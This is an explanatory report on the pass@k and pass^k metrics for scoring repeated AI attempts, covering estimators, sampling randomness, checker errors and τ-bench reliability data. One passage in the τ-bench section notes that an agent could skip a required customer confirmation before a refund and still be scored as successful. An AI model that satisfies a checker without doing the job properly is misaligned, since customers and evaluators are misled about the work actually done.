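# Pass@k and pass^k: two ways to read what an AI model can do

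## What do pass@k and pass^k measure?

Pass@k and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") are two ways of scoring an AI model that attempts the same task several times. Under pass@k, a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, while under pass^k all k attempts must succeed. Researchers report both as percentages over a set of test tasks, and the same model can score near 100% on pass@k and near zero on pass^k for the same tasks.

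Pass@k and pass^k are worth computing only because language models don't always give the same output to the same request. This variation comes from how they produce text.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because each step depends on the text so far, one unlucky draw early in a solution can ruin the rest.

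A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a model gives one token a probability of 80% and the only other token 20%, those probabilities stay the same at T = 1. They become about 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, so "temperature 0" means, by convention, that the software always picks that token.

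That ought to make the output repeatable, and in practice it often doesn't. In an experiment for Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at that AI company sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The researchers traced the differences to the server. Computers round off long sums, the rounding depends on the order of the additions, and that order changes with the number of requests the server happens to process together. Once the team had rewritten the calculations to remove this dependence, all 1,000 answers matched. (Some users no longer have the setting at all: according to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies'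 models, Claude Opus 4.7 comes without adjustable sampling parameters.)

Chance plays a larger role with agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by running commands, calling tools or talking to a user, because a tool may respond differently or more slowly the second time. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on a standard set of software-repair tasks. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. They note that most researchers run each task only once.

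### Attempts, checkers and success rates

An attempt is one independent run of a model on a task, scored as a success or a failure. Papers also call it a trial, a sample or a rollout. "Independent" means that the model carries nothing over from earlier attempts, so repeated attempts are like repeated tosses of the same weighted coin.

The checker is the automatic test that marks an attempt. For a program, it is usually a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct outputs. For a mathematics problem, it may compare the answer with a known one. The rest of this report assumes the checker is right, though checkers do make mistakes.

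The success rate, p, is the probability that a model succeeds on a task in one attempt. It depends on the model, the task, and settings such as temperature. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent with a success rate of 90% on one task and 50% on another. The average of p over all the tasks in a test is pass@1, the score that most tables of results report.

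### The two formulas

Take a single task with success rate p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the chance that this doesn't happen:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

All k attempts succeed with probability p multiplied by itself k times:

pass^k = p^k

At k = 1 both formulas reduce to p. With more attempts pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless p is exactly 0 or 1, in which case neither moves. For eight attempts they come out like this:

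| Success rate p | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | nearly 0 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | 43% |

The 57% in the first row and the 43% in the last add up to 100% because the success rate in one row is the failure rate in the other. A model that succeeds nine times in ten has a 43% chance of eight successes in a row. A model that fails nine times in ten has the same chance of eight failures in a row, so its chance of at least one success is 57%. In general, pass^k at success rate p equals one minus pass@k at success rate 1 − p.

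The symmetry explains which differences between models show up in each measure. If training raises a model's p on some task from 0.1 to 0.5, pass@8 rises by more than 40 points and pass^8 by less than half a point. If it raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, the two gains are swapped. When success is very rare, pass@k is about k times p, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles the score. When failure is very rare, pass^k is about 1 − k(1 − p), so an agent that fails once in a thousand attempts succeeds eight times in a row about 99.2% of the time.

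Anthropic's rule of thumb for engineers is that by k = 10, pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. This is roughly right when p, the success rate on a single attempt, is in the middle of its range, but too strong when p is close to 0 or 1. A task with p = 0.9 still has a pass^10 of 35%, and one with p = 0.1 has a pass@10 of only 65%.

For a whole test, researchers compute pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average across tasks, so with repeated attempts the results depend heavily on how success rates vary between tasks. A model with a success rate of 0.5 on every task has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. The first model has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%, while the second scores 50% on both measures for any number of attempts. Either pass@8 or pass^8 can therefore distinguish the two models, but pass@1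 can't.

### Pass@k: finding a program that works

Pass@k comes from research on generating computer programs. Researchers had often scored a generated program by how closely its text matched a reference solution, which penalises a correct program for being written differently. In C++, for example, "if (b)" and "if (b == true)" do the same thing when b is a true-or-false value. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) scored programs by running them instead.

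Their system translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary English, into C++. A model proposed up to 100 translations of each line, with a probability for each. The system assembled the most probable combination, compiled it and ran it on some test cases. If it failed, the system tried the next most probable combination, and so on until one passed or the budget ran out. The first candidate worked about a quarter of the time. With a budget of 100 trials, the system found a working program 44.7% of the time.

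Kulal and colleagues called their measure "success rate at B", where B is the budget, and never used the name pass@k in their paper. Each candidate was by design different from the ones already tried, so their trials weren't independent and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k doesn't describe their numbers. Later work kept the idea of allowing a fixed number of tries and counting a problem as solved if one of them works.

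The name and modern definition of pass@k became standard through *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), in which Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. They credited the measure to Kulal's group and applied it to independent samples. They wrote 164 small Python problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and had Codex attempt each problem many times. The largest version, with 12 billion parameters, had a pass@1 of 28.8%, a pass@10 of 46.8% and a pass@100 of 72.3% (the paper's abstract gives 70.2% for pass@100).

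Three of the problems show where such gains come from. The first asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and Codex succeeded on it with probability 0.9. The second asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions, and its success rate was 0.17. The third asks for a function that undoes a simple scrambling of letters in groups of three, and its success rate was 0.005, or one attempt in 200. By the formula, the chance of at least one success is 84% for the second problem with ten attempts, and 39% for the third with a hundred. With only one attempt, Codex would nearly always have been scored as unable to solve the third problem.

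Chen's group also found that the best temperature depended on k. For a mid-sized Codex model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which raises pass@100 because a hundred near-copies of one wrong program are no more likely to pass than a single copy.

Pass@k assumes that something can pick out a working program from the k samples. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best sample when the choice is made by an oracle that already knows the unit tests. They tested a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions, and a single attempt solved 37.7% of the problems. With 100 attempts, using the unit tests to choose among them raised the share to 77.5%, while choosing the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token raised it only to 44.5%. Most of the gain from repeated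 attempts therefore depended on having the tests, so it is available to a programmer with a good test suite but not to someone who wants a single suggestion while typing and has written no tests.

### Pass^k: getting it right every time

A customer who asks an airline to change a booking has one conversation with the agent, so the airline can't run it eight times and keep the best result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for this kind of work. The benchmark tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, with a second language model playing the customer. It checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct final state and gave the customer the information they asked for.

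They wrote that pass@k suits tasks such as coding with good unit tests, where more attempts help in the "discovery" of a solution. For customer service, which calls for "reliability and consistency", they preferred pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. The task stays fixed across attempts, but the simulated customer may phrase the request differently or bring up details in another order, so an agent with a high pass^k must handle variations that shouldn't affect the outcome.

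Yao and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their checker. The shop's rules require an agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before issuing a refund, but an agent could skip that step, still leave the database correct, and be counted as successful. Pass^k therefore measures how often an agent satisfies the checker on all k attempts, which is a slightly weaker standard than doing the job properly every time.

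### The same numbers as evidence about training

Both measures began as tools for deciding whether a system was good enough to use. Since 2025, researchers have also used pass@k as evidence in a debate about how training changes a model. Following that debate requires three more terms.

A chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces before its final answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model produces chains of thought and answers, a checker marks them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study, though it may already have had a good deal of other training.

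RLVR usually raises pass@1. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model can then do things the base model couldn't, or only does more often what the base model already did occasionally. Both sides have used pass@k at large k to try to settle it, which assumes that a rare success is evidence of an ability. Someone who judges ability by pass^k would not accept that assumption.

If a model succeeds on 3 attempts in 10 at some task, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) is 94%. Its chance of succeeding all eight times (pass^8) is less than one in ten thousand.

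## How are the two numbers computed, and what distorts them?

The formulas 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k depend on the success rate p, which is unknown. An evaluator has to estimate pass@k and pass^k from a record of attempts, such as 8 successes in 10.

### Estimating from a record of attempts

The most direct way to measure pass@8 is to run eight attempts at each task and see whether any succeeds. Chen and colleagues point out that the result can be very noisy, since each task contributes only a yes or a no. They ran n = 200 attempts per problem instead, counted the c successes, and calculated how often a random selection of k attempts from the 200 would have contained at least one success. The same method works for pass^k:

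pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, or zero if there are fewer than k items. C(n − c, k) counts the groups of k attempts that contain only failures, and C(c, k) counts the groups that contain only successes.

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that their estimates would average out to the true value if the whole experiment were repeated many times. Any k attempts chosen without looking at their results are independent, so the probability that all of them succeed is p^k. The pass^k estimator is the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. The groups overlap, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because each group has the same expected value. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves this by showing that the expected value of C(c, k) is C(n, k) × p^k. The same argument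 applied to failures shows that the pass@k estimator is unbiased. Neither estimator is defined when n is smaller than k, so ten attempts can't give a pass^20 without some extra assumption about how success rates vary.

Chen's group tried the shortcut of inserting the observed rate c/n into the original formula for pass@k, but rejected it because the result was consistently too low. Some of the gap remained even when n was more than five times k. The gap also shrank as n grew, so a laboratory could make the same model look better by running more attempts.

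The bias comes from the curvature of the formulas. Suppose the true success rate p is 0.8, and one record of ten attempts has nine successes while another has seven. Putting the observed rates, 0.9 and 0.7, into p^8 gives 43% and 6%, which average 24%, although the true value is 17%. The overestimate from the first record is larger than the underestimate from the second. The pass@k formula curves the other way, so the same method gives estimates that are too low on average.

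Some sources still use insertion. Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, an explainer for developers, gives the unbiased formula for pass@k but (c/n)^k for pass^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business tasks with 20 runs per task, also defines single-task pass^k by insertion. For a task with 19 successes in 20 runs, insertion gives a pass^20 of 36%, while the unbiased estimate is zero because the only group of 20 runs includes the failure. Pass^k scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare when k is close to n, unless both papers state their formula.

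### Eight successes in ten

If a model succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task, there are 45 ways to choose eight of those attempts, and only one consists entirely of successes. The unbiased estimate of pass^8 is therefore 1/45, or 2.2%. Inserting the observed success rate into p^k gives 0.8^8, or 17%. If p really is 0.8, then 17% is correct and the unbiased estimate is far too low in this case.

But an agent with p = 0.8 doesn't always succeed eight times in ten. With ten attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass^8 has only four possible values:

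| Successes in 10 | Unbiased pass^8 | Inserted pass^8 | How often this happens if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| 9 | 20% | 43% | 27% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 17% | 30% |
| 7 or fewer | 0 | 6% or less | 32% |

Weighted by how often they happen, the unbiased estimates average 16.8%, which is exactly 0.8^8. The inserted ones average 28.7%.

The unbiased figure means very little for a single task, because its standard deviation in this example is 30 percentage points. Averaged over 500 such tasks, the errors mostly cancel and the standard deviation falls to about 1.3 points. Averaging doesn't reduce the 12-point excess from insertion, because its expected size is the same on every task.

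*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the worst-case noise in pass@k, using the value of p that makes the estimate least certain. On MBPP, a set of 974 short programming problems, the 95% margin of error was 1.4 or 2.0 points, depending on the setting. The paper recommends running two to four times as many attempts as k.

### One distribution behind both measures

A model has a separate success rate for each task in a test suite. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats these rates as a distribution, and pass@k and pass^k are both averages over it. In the paper's example, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest, which gives a pass@1 of 35%, a pass^2 of 19% and a pass@2 of 51%.

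Those three numbers aren't independent of each other. The chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both succeed, and 35 + 35 − 19 = 51. For larger k, multiplying out (1 − p)^k and averaging over tasks gives:

pass@k = C(k, 1) × pass^1 − C(k, 2) × pass^2 + C(k, 3) × pass^3 − …

The signs alternate up to the last term, pass^k. The formula also holds with the two measures swapped, because the same algebra applies to failures and successes. Either full curve can therefore be calculated from the other, so the two contain the same information.

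If only pass@8 is known, pass^8 could still fall anywhere in a wide range, so papers need to report both. Rounding also makes the conversion useless for most published figures. At k = 8, the formula multiplies pass^4 by 70, so an error of 0.1 points in pass^4 moves pass@8 by seven points.

At k = 2, the difference between pass@k and pass^k is the share of tasks on which one attempt passes and the other fails. *The test your agent never took*, an article by the evaluation company LayerLens, reports two runs of a 500-task suite in which the verdict changed on 10.6% of tasks. Pass@2 was therefore 10.6 points higher than pass^2.

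The earlier comparison of two models with a pass@1 of 50% shows how much the shape of the distribution matters. The table below adds a model whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Success rates | pass@2 | pass^2 | pass@8 | pass^8 | pass@100 | pass^100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every task | 75% | 25% | 99.6% | 0.4% | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 67% | 33% | 89% | 11% | 99% | 1% |
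| 1 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For a given pass@1, the two measures are furthest apart when every task has the same success rate. Putting a suite's overall pass@1 into the formulas assumes equal success rates, which is far from true for real agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that an agent built on DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. With equal success rates, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%. Another agent, built on the larger model Devstral-2, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, where equal success rates would have given a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 10%. Both agents must have had many tasks that they solved nearly always and many that they solved almost never.

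### What happens as k grows

For any task with p above 0, (1 − p)^k shrinks towards 0 as k increases, so pass@k approaches the share of tasks with p above 0. Pass^k approaches the share of tasks with p equal to 1, because p^k shrinks towards 0 for any lower p.

Neither limit is very informative about a language model. At temperature 1, sampling from the full vocabulary gives every token some probability, so every possible text, including a correct solution, has some probability. If the length limit leaves room for that solution, pass@k eventually approaches 100% even for a very weak model, though the number of attempts needed may be astronomical. Incorrect answers also have some probability, so hardly any task has p exactly equal to 1. Many evaluators exclude the least likely tokens, which can make p exactly zero. Chen's group, for example, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together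 made up 95% of the probability. A value of pass@k or pass^k is useful only together with its k.

The engineer Marc Brooker (2026) makes a practical version of this complaint on his blog. He calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" and says a fairly low k can make almost anything look good. For example, a fair die rolled ten times shows at least one six 84% of the time.

No number of failures proves that a model's success rate p is zero. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the success rate after 0 successes in n attempts. If p were higher, at least one attempt would succeed more than 95% of the time. The bound is about 3% after 100 straight failures and 0.3% after 1,000. The approximation is rougher for ten attempts, where 3/n gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%.

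The estimates can therefore be far from the true values when k is close to n. After 200 failures in 200 attempts, the estimate of pass@100 is zero, but p could be 1.5%, which would make pass@100 78%. Codex's success rate on the unscrambling problem was 0.005, and at that rate 200 attempts would all fail about 37% of the time. Similarly, ten successes in ten attempts give an estimated pass^8 of 100%, but they are compatible with a success rate of 0.74, which would make pass^8 only 9%.

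### Attempts that influence each other

All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models an agent's run as a chain of random steps, lists this assumption, and Milletarì and Kundu also make it. In real tests, it can fail because attempts may share a server fault, a stored tool response or a file left behind by an earlier attempt.

Suppose an agent depends on a search tool that works on half of all days, at random. The agent succeeds 90% of the time when the tool works and 10% of the time when it doesn't, so its overall success rate is 50%. If an evaluator makes eight attempts on eight different days, pass@8 is 99.6% and pass^8 is 0.4%. If the evaluator makes all eight on one day, pass@8 is 78% and pass^8 is 22%. The shared fault narrows the gap between the two measures, just as variation between tasks does. Both pairs are correct,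 but a user who retries a failed request within a few minutes will get results closer to the second pair.

In the extreme case, an evaluator accidentally reuses the same random numbers for every attempt, on software that is otherwise repeatable. All k attempts are then identical, so pass@k and pass^k both equal pass@1. Dependence between attempts can also help the agent. If it reads the error message from a failed attempt before trying again, its next attempt may well be more likely to succeed, and pass@k for independent attempts no longer describes its chance of success.

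### Temperature

Temperature can change the success rates as well as the variety of the attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with the same scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and read the results). Devstral-2 scored 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at temperature 0, a difference well within the noise.

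Retrying can help even at temperature 0. The largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 in the whole study, 24.9 points, came from Devstral-2 at that setting, with a different scaffold. (The paper's introduction describes 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance. That can't be right if it means pass@5 minus pass^5, which for DeepSWE-preview is 37.4 points.)

Bjarnason and his co-authors traced how this happens. For DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1, the median first difference between two runs came at the fifth token. At temperature 0 it came at the 56th, still very early in a long run. In one example, a different model worked at temperature 0 on a change to Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs began with the same 93 tokens. Then one proposed searching for a particular piece of code, and the other proposed checking Django's source code more generally.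 The first run looked in a single file, inserted its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

A fair comparison of two models' pass@k therefore has to state the temperature, and a result at one temperature may not hold at another. If researchers tune the temperature for their own model and leave the other at a default setting, they can create a difference unrelated to ability.

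### Too few runs, too few tasks

The 60,000 runs in that study came from testing twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on 500 tasks. When the same combination was retested, its score across all 500 tasks had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, so an apparent improvement from 31% to 33% could easily be luck.

The paper calculates how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement in pass@1, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a one-point improvement takes 36 runs per agent, a two-point improvement about 9, a five-point improvement two, and a ten-point improvement one. Estimating pass^8 at all takes at least eight runs.

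More runs can't make up for too few tasks, though. Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of uncertainty in a pass@1 score. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the score is:

(variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) / N) / M

Running each task more times reduces only the uncertainty caused by variation between runs. For 500 tasks with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the score is 2.2 percentage points with one run per task, 1.4 with ten, and 1.3 with infinitely many. With ten runs per task, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

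An evaluator who only wants to know how an agent does on those 500 tasks can settle the question with enough runs. The choice of tasks becomes a source of error when the 500 are supposed to represent all software repairs. Even then, the formula treats them as a random sample, and benchmark designers rarely choose tasks at random.

### Errors by the checker

So far we have assumed that the checker is always right. Suppose instead that it accepts 1% of wrong attempts, at random, and that a model can't solve a task. The model's measured pass@1 is then 1%, which hardly anyone would notice, but its pass@10 is 10% and its pass@100 is 63%. Its pass^8 stays practically zero, because eight false acceptances in a row almost never happen.

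False rejections, by contrast, mainly lower pass^k. If a model always solves a task and the checker rejects 1% of correct attempts, pass@k is nearly perfect for any k above one, but pass^10 falls to 90% and pass^100 to 37%. A checker error rate that is harmless at k = 1 can therefore dominate pass@k or pass^k when k is large. If the model's true success rate is p, and the checker accepts a fraction a of wrong attempts and rejects a fraction r of correct ones, the measured success rate is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a. Pass@k and pass^k then reflect this measured rate rather than p.

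Real checkers make systematic errors. If a test requires a detail missing from the instructions, it may reject every reasonable solution, so the task counts as unsolved at any k. This happened with some faulty tasks in τ-bench. A gap in the tests may let through a specific wrong program, and a model is more likely to write that program the more attempts it makes. In mathematics, a checker that tests only the final answer will accept a lucky guess.

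Tests may also check less than the user cares about. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared automatic scoring with a stricter standard, which was whether the code was good enough to merge into the project as it stood. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, succeeded on 38% of the issues by automatic scoring, plus or minus 19 points. METR concluded that automatic scoring overestimates capabilities. Part of the overestimate comes from a difference in standards rather than faulty tests, since a program can work perfectly and still have poor documentation.

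### Figures that don't measure what they seem to

The estimators count attempts, and their results are meaningless if n and c count anything else. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when n is the number of unit tests and c the number passed. If an agent writes one program that passes 4 of its 10 tests, it has failed the task, but treating the tests as attempts gives a "pass@5" of 97.6%. Another failed program that passes 2 of its 5 tests scores 100%.

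On synthetic data, this mistake raised scores of 0–12% to about 96% or more. In a small trial with a real coding agent on five tasks, the agent passed an average of 80% of the tests per task but solved only one task in five. Jiang and colleagues call the mistake current practice, but their evidence for its size comes from their own benchmark, and at least one other paper, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, counts whole runs correctly. They call their corrected score "reliability@k", but it is ordinary pass@k, which requires only one success.

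Other figures are calculated rather than measured. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, write that "empirical testing reveals" that an agent might achieve 97% on pass@3 and only about 34% on pass^3. The formulas give the same values for p = 0.7, since 1 − 0.3^3 is 97.3% and 0.7^3 is 34.3%. A real agent would produce this pair only if its success rate were 0.7 on every task, and the success rates of the agents in the randomness study varied widely from task to task.

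The paper cites a consultancy's guide, Digital Applied's *Building an AI Agent Evaluation Pipeline* (2026), which calculates both numbers for an agent with an assumed success rate of 70%. The guide cites Schmid, whose example is an imaginary airline agent that rebooks flights, so none of these numbers come from testing an agent.

Schmid's example also contains a subtler mistake. He reads the 34.3% as the chance that the agent handles three consecutive rebooking requests. That is right if the requests are different and chosen at random from the agent's usual work, since the chance that all three succeed is then pass@1 cubed, even if the success rate varies from request to request. But pass^3 is the chance of succeeding three times on the same request, and it is higher than 34.3% whenever some requests are easier for the agent than others.

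## How often can an agent repeat a success?

Schmid's airline agent is imaginary, but researchers have measured pass^k for real customer-service agents since 2024, when Yao and colleagues published τ-bench. The original version has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

### One attempt at a τ-bench task

Each attempt starts from the same database of invented records, with 500 customers and 1,000 orders for the shop, and 500 customers and 2,000 reservations for the airline. The agent receives the company's written policy and tools for looking up and changing records (15 for the shop and 13 for the airline). In the original experiments, GPT-4 played the customer, following an instruction that sets out who the customer is, what they want, and what they'll accept instead. The agent can't read this instruction and the customer can't see the agent's tool calls, so the agent has to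 ask questions and report what it finds.

At each turn the agent either writes to the customer or calls a tool, up to a limit of 30 actions. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the state correct handling would have produced, and that the agent gave the customer any information the task requires. There is no partial credit, so an agent that makes four of five requested changes scores the same as one that makes none.

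Much of the difficulty comes from the policy, because the tools enforce only some of its rules. The airline's booking tool accepts a number of bags, but the agent has to work out the correct charge from the passenger's membership tier and cabin. A passenger may also ask to move a basic-economy flight. The policy forbids this but allows cancellation within a limited period, so the agent should explain the rule and offer to cancel and rebook. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy, GPT-4o's airline score fell by more than 20 points, while its shop score changed much less.

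### What GPT-4o could repeat in 2024

GPT-4o was the best model in that first study, with a pass^1 of about 61% on the shop tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, but its results are still a good example of how to read pass^8.

The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1. The database was the same each time, and the tools always return the same result for the same call on the same records. Most of the variation came from the customer's wording and the order in which the customer gave details. The agent's own replies could also differ slightly because of the rounding effects that Thinking Machines traced.

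GPT-4o's fall from 61% to under 25% is smaller than it would have been if the model had succeeded with probability 0.61 on every task. Its pass^8 would then have been 0.61^8, or 1.9%, less than a tenth of the reported figure. GPT-4o's success rates, like those of the software-repair agents, must therefore have differed widely between tasks.

Another set of GPT-4o's shop results, in the *tau-bench* code repository of Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, shows how widely its success rate varied between tasks. Pass^1 was 60.4%, pass^2 49.1%, pass^3 43.0% and pass^4 38.3%. The variance of the tasks' success rates is pass^2 minus the square of pass^1, which gives a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points. Success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have a standard deviation of 29 points, so GPT-4o's were clustered towards 0% and 100%.

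Dividing pass^2 by pass^1 gives the chance that an agent that has succeeded at a task once will succeed at it again. For GPT-4o, this was 81%. After two successes, the chance of a third was 88%, and after three, the chance of a fourth was 89%. The chance rose because the tasks the agent had already repeated successfully were, on average, easier for it, not because it learned between attempts.

### Eight customers with eight different requests

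Schmid's example blurred the difference between serving k customers with the same request and serving k customers with different requests, which is large at k = 8. If eight customers arrive with different requests, chosen at random from the 115 tasks, the agent has a 61% chance of success with each and about a 1.9% chance of serving all eight. A manager who used the pass^8 figure to estimate that second chance would be far too optimistic.

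The repository lists pass^k for k = 1 to 4, which is enough to compare the two situations in full. The conversion formula given earlier turns these four values into pass@4, and one minus pass@4 is the chance that all four attempts at one request fail.

| Four customers | Agent serves all four | Serves some | Serves none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with the same request | 38% | 42% | 19% |
| Each with a different request | 13% | 84% | 2.5% |

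On average the agent serves 2.4 customers out of four in both rows, but when the requests are identical, it is much more likely to serve all four or none. This matters to an airline because one cancelled flight can send hundreds of people to the agent with nearly the same problem. Pass^k describes that day reasonably well, but pass^1 raised to the power k is a better guide to an ordinary day of mixed requests.

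### Failures that weren't the agent's fault

An agent can also fail a τ-bench task because of a mistake by the simulated customer or by the people who wrote the task. Yao and colleagues read one GPT-4o conversation for each of the 115 shop tasks, and 40 of these conversations had failed. They traced four failures to typos or ambiguities in their own instructions, which they corrected, and blamed the agent for the other 36. In a third of those 36, the agent gave a tool the wrong details, such as the wrong order number. In a quarter, it made a decision that broke the policy or missed a required procedure. In the rest, it gave the customer wrong information or dealt with only part of the request.

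The simulated customer was a larger problem. Barres and colleagues extended the benchmark in 2025 as τ²-bench, which adds 114 technical-support tasks for a telephone company. In these tasks the customer also has tools, such as an airplane-mode switch on a simulated phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. The team also read 150 shop and airline conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both parts. The customer made at least one mistake in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the shop conversations, and the mistake was critical to the task in 13% and 12%, respectively.

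Error rates like these limit pass^8, so some of the unreliability in τ-bench scores must come from the simulated customer. If the customer made a critical mistake in 13% of airline conversations at random, and the mistake always caused a failure, a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of 0.87^8, or 33%. The real limit is probably higher, because the mistakes are likely to cluster in tasks with complicated instructions, and the original study didn't use GPT-4.1 as the simulator.

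In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy says it can't cancel, and others contained the wrong passenger details. Some tasks asked for flights on dates that had already passed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 tasks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

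Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^1 from 44% to 62%. On the original 50 tasks, the scores of 13 agents ranged from 21.3% to 58.8%, according to Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)*. On the 26 sound tasks, the range was 32.1% to 83.1%, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the clean set. If both pages cover the same 13 agents, those agents passed about a quarter of their attempts at the faulty tasks, so at least some of those tasks could still be passed.

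Sierra repaired the faulty tasks instead of dropping them. It released τ³-bench in March 2026 with fixes to 27 airline tasks and 26 retail tasks. Sierra's *tau3-bench* now has 375 tasks in four areas: airline, retail, telecom and banking. For the models the maintainers retested, the repairs raised airline pass^1 by roughly 14 to 20 points, about as much as dropping the faulty tasks had. Changes in retail scores ranged from a small decrease to a gain of about 5.5 points. A τ-bench airline score from 2024 or 2025 therefore can't be compared with one from τ³-bench, because much of any apparent improvement may come from the repairs.

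Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were more accurate on clean tasks but not reliably more consistent. This makes sense because they count an agent that fails every attempt at a task as perfectly consistent, so a task with an impossible answer key lowers accuracy without lowering consistency.

### Has consistency risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues provide the most direct evidence available that agents' reliability has not kept pace with their accuracy. They tested 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo of spring 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash of spring 2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a set of general questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and run code. Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years, but overall reliability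 improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, shows the same pattern in the newest models. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

Besides repeated success, the overall "reliability" score here depends on whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, whether it copes with reworded instructions, whether it takes its actions in the same order each time, and whether its running costs are steady. An agent therefore loses points for reaching the right result by a different route each time, which is reasonable for an auditor but irrelevant to a customer.

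Outcome consistency is the part that bears on pass^k. For each task it is (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate over the five attempts, and the score is the average over tasks. Five successes or five failures give 1, a four-to-one split gives 0.36, and a three-to-two split gives 0.04. Because repeated failure counts as much as repeated success, a very weak agent can score well. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of an agent that succeeds 71.1% of the time. A fault in the test software can also raise the score. A missing component made agents fail every GAIA task with an Excel file, so each of those tasks scored 1 until the Princeton team fixed the problem.

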